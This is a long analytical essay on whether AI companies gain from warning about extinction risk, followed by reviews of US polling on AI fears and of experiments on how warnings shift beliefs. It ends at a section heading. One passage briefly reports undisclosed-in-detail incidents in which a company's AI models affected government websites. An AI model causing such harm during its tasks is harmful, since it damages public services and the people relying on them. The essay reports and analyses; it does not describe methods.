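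Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original date and can't check the new one. The prospectus offers some evidence, since Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in it, and a false statement there would be legally dangerous. But outsiders can't tell how much revenue the delay costs, and the products that bring in money this quarter came out on time. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that Anthropic gave investors no figure for its safety spending in a draft of the prospectus. The company has said that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one sample week in July.

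Warnings most clearly hurt the companies politically. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, describes lawmakers and White House advisers who wish the industry's leaders would stop talking. Republican Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", and Republican Senator John Curtis said the companies were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in selling AI to the public. Companies also can't control how strongly lawmakers react to the warnings. Some lawmakers believe them and want to go much further than the companies do. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The bill would outlaw what the leading companies are trying to build.

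Curi also describes how Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models had affected government websites. The company told officials on Thursday 8 October and published a blog post on the Friday evening, when few people read the news. Anthropic says it briefed the government as soon as its reviews were complete. If the company profited from every kind of fear, it would have published the post at a busier time. The episode does fit a narrower version of the advertising argument, in which companies talk freely about how powerful AI may become but much more quietly about what has already gone wrong with their products.

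### What employees may say

Mowshowitz argues that AI companies' warnings can't be marketing, because companies that wanted to frighten the public would encourage their researchers to give interviews, and these companies discourage it. He writes that this is why Palisade Research's films about extinction risk feature mostly former employees. He says the discouragement is mainly cultural pressure and sometimes a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic.

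He doesn't document the restrictions, though OpenAI's old exit agreements, which Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, are a well-documented example. The restrictions also aren't absolute, since Evan Hubinger posted his estimate while working at Anthropic and two current Google DeepMind researchers spoke to Palisade. The conclusion also goes too far, because many companies advertise heavily but forbid staff to talk to reporters in order to control the message. Such restrictions are evidence against the idea that companies gain from any warning at all, but companies could still gain from warnings their executives have worded. Coxon complains that executives soften their language for the press, which suggests that the approved version is milder than what staff would say.

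### What warnings have earned

In his November essay, Amodei openly writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wonders whether some candidates praise the practice because they want the job. Even so, a reputation that attracts researchers is very valuable in an industry where a few hundred of them can decide which company leads.

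Caution may attract customers too. Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). In that case, Anthropic is selling the promise that its model is safer than others, and its warnings create demand that its safety work meets. This explanation fits Anthropic better than the theory that people buy Claude because it might be dangerous.

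Warnings have also given companies access to government. Congressional offices asked Anthropic what its ideas would look like as law, and the heads of six large companies signed the White House accord on AI safety in September. But Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang also signed it, so a company did not need to have issued warnings to be invited. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

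Psychologists have tested whether a warning makes a product more tempting. In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), Brad Bushman and Angela Stack had students read descriptions of violent television programmes, some with a warning label, and rate how much they wanted to watch them. The labels increased interest. The usual explanation is that people resent being told to avoid something and so want it more.

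Claude Mythos Preview is the closest match in AI to the experiment, because Anthropic kept it from most people. A general warning about extinction doesn't forbid anyone from using anything. The students also knew that watching a violent programme would probably do them no harm, and that they could avoid any harm by not watching, whereas refusing to use a chatbot wouldn't protect anyone from a rogue superintelligence. They were rating how much they wanted to watch a programme, but a bank choosing software consults lawyers, works within a budget and can hold someone responsible for a bad choice. The experiment shows that warnings can attract people, which some defenders of the companies dismiss as absurd, but it can't show how often that happens with AI.

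### Who has come out ahead

Advertising is the best supported of the three ways critics say warnings benefit companies, though the evidence mainly concerns warnings about hacking and other abilities that customers want to buy. There is little evidence that warning of extinction helps companies sell shares.

The warnings have not distracted people from present harms, if that was the companies' aim. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, told Axios that his party should campaign on data centres, jobs and children, and Democrats hostile to data centres did well in the midterm elections. Amodei also publicly fought a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws, though a company trying to avoid rules on present harms would have welcomed the attempt.

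No AI company has captured a federal regulator, because Congress has not yet passed an AI law for one to enforce. Anthropic has tried to shape such a law, though, and its draft looks more like an attempt to protect itself than to shut out start-ups.

Anthropic has probably gained overall from its warnings. Its reputation for caution attracts staff and perhaps customers, and the warnings did not stop a record share sale. But it has lost the trust of some officials and, after the leak, of many safety advocates who had been its allies. OpenAI seems to have done worse. Altman cited alarm about safety as a reason for keeping the company off the stock market, and Alex Bores, a Democrat in New York's state assembly, says OpenAI's proposals are vague and that it really wants to stop states from regulating. Google has said less than either company and has other businesses to rely on.

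Meta and Nvidia chose to reassure the public rather than warn it. That has not spared Nvidia criticism in Washington, where Senator Elizabeth Warren now cites Huang's conduct as proof that Congress must regulate his industry. Nvidia also took part in the $26 billion private sale that accompanied Anthropic's listing, so it has a financial interest in the company whose fears Huang dismisses.

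## What surveys show the public believes

Senators who complain that AI executives are panicking the country assume that the public has been paying attention to those executives. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI often enough to show how worried they are, what they worry about and when the worry grew. Polls are less useful for finding out what caused the worry, though the timing rules out some explanations.

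### One jump in 2023

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, runs the most useful long-running survey. Since 2021 it has asked a national panel of adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The results below come from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

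| Survey | More concerned than excited | Both equally | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

In 2021, Pew used a longer question, which first explained that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and then asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). Dropping this explanation probably made little difference, since concern rose by only one point between the two versions. The 14-point jump came less than eight months later, with the wording unchanged.

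OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December 2022 survey, so most respondents had probably never used anything like it. By August 2023, ChatGPT was famous, and the news had covered both the open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction.

If a funded campaign created the concern, it should explain why concern levelled off as well as why it jumped. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's tally of the movement's money grew by about 80% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, and donors began paying for videos aimed at a mass audience. Yet the share of worried Americans was the same in June 2026 as in August 2023. Concern was also fairly common before the movement had much money. In 2021, 37% of Americans were already more concerned than excited, and the Future of Life Institute's budget was only a few million euros.

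A campaign could still have raised concern all at once. The letter, the statement and the spread of ChatGPT all fall within the months of the jump, and this series can't separate their effects. Later spending may also have sustained worry that would otherwise have faded. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports an annual survey with Bentley University, shows some fading: 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Pew's question also doesn't measure intensity, so someone who has gone from uneasy to terrified gives the same answer as before. The plateau is good evidence against the idea that grants steadily increase fear, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how much the warnings of 2023 mattered.

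Although the total stayed flat, concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. The sample for each age group is small, so the exact size of these changes is uncertain. Still, a propaganda campaign would be unlikely to raise concern among young adults while lowering it among older ones. Worry about jobs seems a likelier explanation for the rise among the young, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs went from 61% to 73% in two years.

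### Before and after September 2026

Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June, before the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation. The best guide to opinion in the autumn is a question Quinnipiac University asked before and after those events, about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, 55% expected more harm, up from 44% in April 2025. The figure was 53% in the follow-up, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.

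In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A rise that small may be due to chance.

Opinion about the speed of AI barely changed between February and September. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question from 24 to 28 September, and 64% said "too fast", Boston 25 News reported.

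General opinion stayed roughly the same after the most heavily reported warnings yet, even though 69% of the Reuters respondents said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Most of the shift toward negative views that Quinnipiac measured had happened by March. Opinion about extinction may have changed more, but the polls on it from before and after September are worded differently, and wording greatly affects the answers.

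### A third of Americans, or two-thirds

ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. Of these, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to ABC's report, carried by The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A few weeks earlier, David Shor, whose polling firm works for Democrats, reported in a post quoted by thezvi that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose a threat to humanity's survival.

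In Shor's poll, 64% of voters said it is likely that AI *could pose a threat* to humanity's survival, while in ABC's poll, 33% of adults said the risk of extinction is high. These results are consistent because the questions differ. Someone who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10% could consider that a threat and answer "very likely" to Shor's question, but not call the risk high in ABC's poll. Shor's figure also combines two levels of agreement, whereas ABC's includes only the top level. Shor polled voters rather than all adults, though that probably matters less.

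Politico and the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September for a third poll. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These groups total 63%, and The Blaze wrote that more than half believe AI could wipe out humanity. Without the people who saw a moderate risk, the total is 37%. Similarly, Quinnipiac's September poll found 73% concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

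In May 2023, 61% of Americans already held the broad belief that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). None of these questions specifies a time frame, so a respondent may be thinking of 2030 or 2300. The pollsters also didn't ask for a probability, whereas AI Impacts did in its survey of researchers.

Concern about AI's effect on work also rises as survey questions take in more people or more kinds of harm, though the pollsters questioned somewhat different groups. In March, 30% of employed people told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 41% of workers worried about losing their job or having their hours cut. Half of Americans feared that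 AI could put somebody in their household out of work, according to Lange and Rozen's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters* reports that 62% of working-class voters worried about their own job, their household income or the jobs of people close to them.

### Which dangers people fear most

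Extinction ranked last among the five dangers ABC reported. Respondents most often called hacking of secure computer systems a high risk (73%), followed by the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%). Majorities in both parties worry about hacking and jobs, but 66% of Democrats worry about inequality, compared with 36% of Republicans.

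Hacking probably owes its place to the summer's news, but respondents could choose it only because the survey listed it. In August 2025, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,446 adults about a different set of dangers. Political chaos came first at 77%, followed by permanent job losses at 71%, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). Chapman University, which has surveyed Americans about their fears for twelve years, announced in 2026 that AI had entered the top ten for the first time. But 2026 was also the first year the survey included questions specifically about AI, according to *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, on the Greek site Gazzetta. Harm to politics from AI came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, but because the questions were new, nobody can say where it would have ranked in 2024.

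These surveys ask people to rate how frightening they find each item on a list of AI risks, which they may not have been thinking about beforehand. The ranking within a single list is still informative because every item gets the same prompt, and people consistently rank misuse and job losses above rogue machines. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose in September, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own.

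Fear about jobs has also grown, while Pew's general measure did not change. The share of people who expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 in Pew's surveys. In Gallup's surveys, which ask about the next ten years, it rose from 73% to 79% in a year. This weakens the view that donors who care about extinction manufactured public worry, because job loss isn't their main fear. Weiss-Blatt's observation that "human extinction" failed to resonate with the public also needs correcting, since it resonated with a third of the country.

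The US public is less optimistic than AI experts about AI's effects on work and medical care, so it didn't simply copy its fears from them. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reports that 73% of US AI experts expect AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, the figures are 84% and 44%.

### Opinion and salience

AI seems much less important to the public when pollsters ask people about their most important issues than when they ask what people think of AI. In a poll for the magazine The Argument, conducted between 29 May and 3 June, Lakshya Jain asked 3,008 registered voters about both extinction and their most important issues. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.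 More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters polled, left AI out of their top two.

A person can sensibly hold both views. They may expect extinction in two centuries, for example, or think that Congress can do nothing about it. Like Jain, I would guess that most people who hold both are thinking of a theoretical danger that hasn't touched their own lives.

 

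The lowest figure comes from the *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Of 1,500 likely voters surveyed in contested districts from 5 to 14 May, 1% named AI as the top priority for Congress. The question allowed only one answer, so an issue that every voter ranked fourth would score zero.

Shor's method avoids this by ranking 39 issues against each other. Early in the year, AI ranked 29th in a slide deck from his firm, Blue Rose Research (2026), although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous twelve months. After Coxon's resignation, Shor put AI 22nd, about level with crime. Some of that rise probably came late, since Shor reported at the same time that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Answers to general questions about harm and speed had hardly moved by the end of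 September, so the autumn's news seems to have changed how often people think about AI more than their opinion of it.

An issue that is a low priority for the public can suddenly become more important. Jain compares AI with abortion, noting that polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade gave little indication of how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans in 2022.

### Soft opinions and sponsored polls

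Many people don't have a settled view of AI, and how polls count them depends on the answer options. In the September Reuters poll, 39% called AI's effect on society negative, 11% called it positive, and the other half were unsure or didn't answer. In an ABC poll three weeks later, nearly all respondents picked a side, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% calling it good. The negative share was 18 points higher than in the Reuters poll and the positive share 31 points higher.

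Pew's middle option has a similar effect. In a September poll of 37 swing districts by the Cook Political Report, 64% were more concerned than excited about AI and 31% were more excited than concerned, according to Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants*. That poll appears to have offered no middle option, and Pew's figure for the excited is 9%. Swing-district voters aren't the whole country, and the Reuters and ABC questions differ in more than their options. Still, both comparisons suggest that undecided people lean towards AI when made to choose. The claim that only one American in ten likes AI leaves these people out. Critics do feel more strongly than supporters, as 17% in ABC's poll called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

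Advocates and companies also commission polls. In September 2025, Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, asked adults whether AI could be used in dangerous ways, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63% said yes, but the examples in the question steered respondents toward that answer. Working Families Power, the union-backed group behind the New Republic poll, found that 73% agreed that AI should work for working people and "not just make billionaires richer", a statement that is hard to disagree with regardless of one's views on AI.

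News organisations also ask leading questions in their polls. The 2025 Axios Harris poll offered a choice between getting AI right, even if that was slower, and rushing ahead at the risk of mistakes. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that 77% wanted to get it right. In September, Politico asked more plainly about a pause in AI development, and 48% were in favour, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know.

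A survey's sponsorship is a reason to check how its questions are worded, though the wording is sometimes fine. Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strict AI rules, found that 65%, 61% and 60% of likely voters in three states agreed that AI could eventually put humanity's survival at risk, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). Those numbers are close to Shor's and Politico's. Sponsors have more freedom in how they describe the results. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of artists whose work AI threatens, called AI "a vote-moving issue" based on its own survey (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*), but Navigator found its 1% two months later.

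The same caution applies to surveys such as Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Survey* (2026) and Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Google paid for the Ipsos survey, which covers about 21,000 adults in 21 countries. Each sponsor chose its survey's topics and has a side in the dispute.

### Age, party and use

Young Americans used to be the least worried about AI and are now among the most critical. In ABC's poll, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Gallup found that the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. But their worry is more widespread than intense. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 35% of the youngest generation were very concerned about AI, a slightly smaller share than among baby boomers.

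Both parties are worried, Democrats more so. In March, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned, and in October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly, according to YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) affect economy negatively than positively* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll of late September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. President Trump's "hoax" posts of 14 September came between these two polls and may have widened the gap, but the timing alone does not establish that.

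On regulation, however, the gap between the parties barely changed. The Annenberg survey of February and March found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, and ABC's figures for October, on a similar question, were 80% and 54%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also found that views didn't closely follow age or party. The parties may be moving apart, but a difference between two pollsters' results on one question isn't enough to show it.

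Surveys give mixed evidence on whether fear of AI comes from ignorance. In the Quinnipiac survey, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more often very excited, at 12% against 3%. But people rated their own knowledge, and someone who has watched many videos about AI catastrophe may rate it highly. In the Chapman survey, 46% of people who used AI every week feared its effect on politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. Frequent use may reassure people, or people who fear AI may avoid using it.

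### Other countries

People outside the United States also worry about AI. The Stanford report's worldwide figures show both hope and anxiety growing. The share of people who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous reached 52%. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 points in one year. American donors are unlikely to have caused that increase, though Indians do read a lot of American news.

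In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% of respondents expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and Stanford counts these countries among the most optimistic. So people can believe AI is very powerful without fearing it. Whether they fear it may depend on whom they expect to be in charge of it. Across the countries in the Stanford data, an average of 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The figure was 76% in Indonesia and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, which the Stanford report also cites, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, against 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

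### Trust in companies and government

Americans trust AI companies even less than they trust the government. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24% had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders, and 45% had none. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

In a May YouGov survey, CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. Of the respondents, 78% said the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and 78% said they wanted to replace human workers. But 71% said they wanted scientific and medical advances, so many respondents must have chosen this aim along with at least one of the other two. The public seems able to believe that a company is both self-interested and useful, which commentators on the September warnings often found difficult.

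Neither party gains much from this distrust. In ABC's poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 19% trusted the Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither. Two-thirds of Americans think government policy will probably or certainly fail to make sure AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

Yet large majorities want the government to do more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 68% of respondents to its summer survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Respondents may think clumsy regulation is still better than none. Or the word "independent" may have appealed to people who would not leave safety to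 either Washington or the companies.

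## How exposure to warnings changes beliefs

Polls record what people believe about AI, but experiments are better for testing what changes those beliefs. Psychologists began studying how people judge unfamiliar dangers decades before ChatGPT, and political scientists have recently started giving people warnings about AI and measuring the effects.

### How people judge unfamiliar dangers

In the 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and their colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new each one was and how much control people had over it. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences between hazards. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it is new, hard to observe and poorly understood, or if its effects take years to appear. According to *Laypeople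 and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015), which summarises this research, the public's overall sense of risk follows dread closely, and hazards that score high on both dimensions are the most likely to become subjects of public debate.

In Paul Slovic's research, people's perception of a risk depends largely on how much they dread it and how unfamiliar it is. An AI takeover would score very high on both, while a chatbot that helps with homework is familiar, and people choose to use it. This may be why someone can use ChatGPT every day and still tell a pollster that AI could end humanity. When Slovic compared public and expert rankings of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts, who mostly went by expected deaths, ranked it 20th. Researchers can't make the same comparison for extinction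 by AI because they have no past deaths on which to base an estimate.

People also judge a technology by how they feel about it. Those who like it tend to think it is both useful and safe, and those who dislike it tend to think it is neither. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) and *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), two studies that apply Slovic's approach to AI, both describe this pattern as common across technologies. This is strange because powerful technologies are often useful and dangerous for the same reason. Slovic's explanation, the affect heuristic, is that people derive both judgments from a general feeling of liking or dislike. If he is right, a warning about one danger of AI can lower someone's opinion of everything else about it, including matters on which the warning offers no evidence.

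People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973 as the availability heuristic. Extinction by AI has no real examples, so people think of films instead. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which he could picture running up and down Interstate 35. He brought up *Terminator* when discussing the larger danger.

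Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, apply the same idea to campaigning. They report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. They recommend using such stories to get the public's attention, "regardless of how common they may be". This may well work, but it will leave audiences with a less accurate idea of how often such deaths happen. The lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk.

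### Group identity and the party gap

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, found that people tend to judge risks the way others in their group do. One person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but people can lose friends by disagreeing with their group. In a 2009 experiment, Kahan and colleagues asked more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. People who received no information did not divide along cultural lines, but those who read a balanced account of risks and benefits did. Among those readers, egalitarians saw more risk, and people who favour hierarchy and free markets saw more benefit.

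By that logic, Democrats and Republicans could share a worry about AI as long as neither party had a position on it. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the percentage in each party who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
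| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

In the early years, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, and concern rose by about the same amount in both parties when ChatGPT arrived. The gap had closed by 2025, and Democrats then became the more worried party. The new gap is only half as wide as the one in 2021, so "polarised" is too strong a word for the party totals. Opinion changed more among committed partisans. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it hardly changed among moderates in either party.

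Kahan's theory would predict this once party leaders had taken sides, and President Trump returned to office in 2025 with AI investors among his advisers. But Republican concern may have begun to fall before he won, and people often feel better about the country's direction when their own party is in power. Pew finished its interviews in June, before Trump's "hoax" posts, so the posts can't have influenced the 2026 figures.

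After the posts, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Most of the 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans probably predates the posts, since Quinnipiac had found a 21-point gap in March on a similar question about being very concerned. Trump's comparison with climate change could still widen the gap, because it could lead Republicans to treat AI risk like an issue on which they already know their party's position.

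The Los Angeles Times reports that about eight in ten adults, including most Republicans and most Democrats, think it is very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Among other priorities, Republicans give more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment.

Warnings may be the part of the AI debate most likely to divide people. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a correlational study of survey answers, found that views on regulation were more closely tied to politics among people who saw AI mainly as a risk than among those who saw it mainly as an opportunity.

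### Five headlines about extinction

According to the distraction argument, talk of a future catastrophe draws concern away from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about either the existential danger of AI, its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in topic.

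The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. These changes are small, and on a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points, so the reading did not distract them from those harms. This fits the affect heuristic, since a frightening story about one danger seems to have made another look worse too. The effect was weaker in the third experiment and could have been due to chance there.

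One result does support the critics. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that only just missed the usual standard for significance after correction. The larger third experiment, designed to test for the same drop, showed a slight, non-significant rise instead, so the drop was probably a fluke. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a little weaker than the claim in their title. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

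A commentator who takes the extinction risk seriously goes much further in *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, writing that Hoes checked the distraction claim and it "simply is not true". That is close to right for ordinary readers of the news, but critics such as Ryan Calo were at least as worried about lawmakers and companies. A survey respondent can rate both dangers highly, whereas legislative committees have limited time for hearings, foundations have fixed budgets, and newspapers have limited space on the front page. The people who run these institutions might neglect present harms even if reading about extinction didn't change their private opinions.

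Events in late 2023 suggest that institutions differ in which AI risks they address. In October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers as well as the most powerful models. Days later, the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that dealt mainly with catastrophic risks. Only the summit fits the distraction argument, though nobody knows what either would have contained if the extinction statement had never appeared. A proper test would count hearings, grants and articles over several years.

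### A packet of articles and an evening at Harvard

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans much more reading than five headlines. Participants received packets of articles, and anyone who did badly on a reading test was excluded. The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' opinions. Of the 815 participants, 718 read about language models or recommendation systems, described in either human or more mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to almost all the opinions measured. Critics of such language, including Emily Bender, have argued that it misleads the public. They could still be right about its effect over years, which the study did not test.

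The other 97 participants read three articles about severe dangers, one of which compared AI's future power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't, and the corresponding figure for confidence in safety testing was about 37. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence for a change, so a large one doesn't mean that opinion changed a lot.

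The articles had little or no effect on how much people blamed users and developers for harm, or on their overall expectations about AI replacing human work. More surprisingly, the evidence was inconclusive on whether people became more afraid of losing control of AI. The researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which may have hidden a real change.

Hou and colleagues used this packet to check that their method could detect a change of opinion, and it could. The result is weaker evidence of how strongly frightening articles change opinions, because the researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. Some people may have answered more gloomily because they had guessed what the study was about.

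On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, spoke at Harvard about the book they wrote together, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in discussion with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments. Soares and Kestin wrote up a survey of the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies go largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

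The median makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Those who had heard only a little about the subject changed most. Of these 15 people, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it, but two people are too few to show a trend.

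Without a control group, nobody can say how much of the rise the event caused. After an hour on a subject, people can guess which answers the speaker wants, and Kestin and Soares concede that anonymous polling reduces the pressure to give those answers but doesn't remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the results would overstate how persuasive the talk was. A better test would have assigned seats by lottery and surveyed all applicants a week later, including those who didn't get a seat.

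The audience was also self-selected. The 89 may really have changed their minds, but they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and many already put the risk at about even odds. They might have been unusually open to Soares's argument, or they might have heard most of it before. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the same talk would affect a random sample of Americans.

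The audience, especially the newcomers, also became more confident in its estimates. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people genuinely changed their beliefs. It could equally mean that an hour with one well-prepared advocate makes a difficult question seem easier than it is.

### Reassurance, messengers and dates

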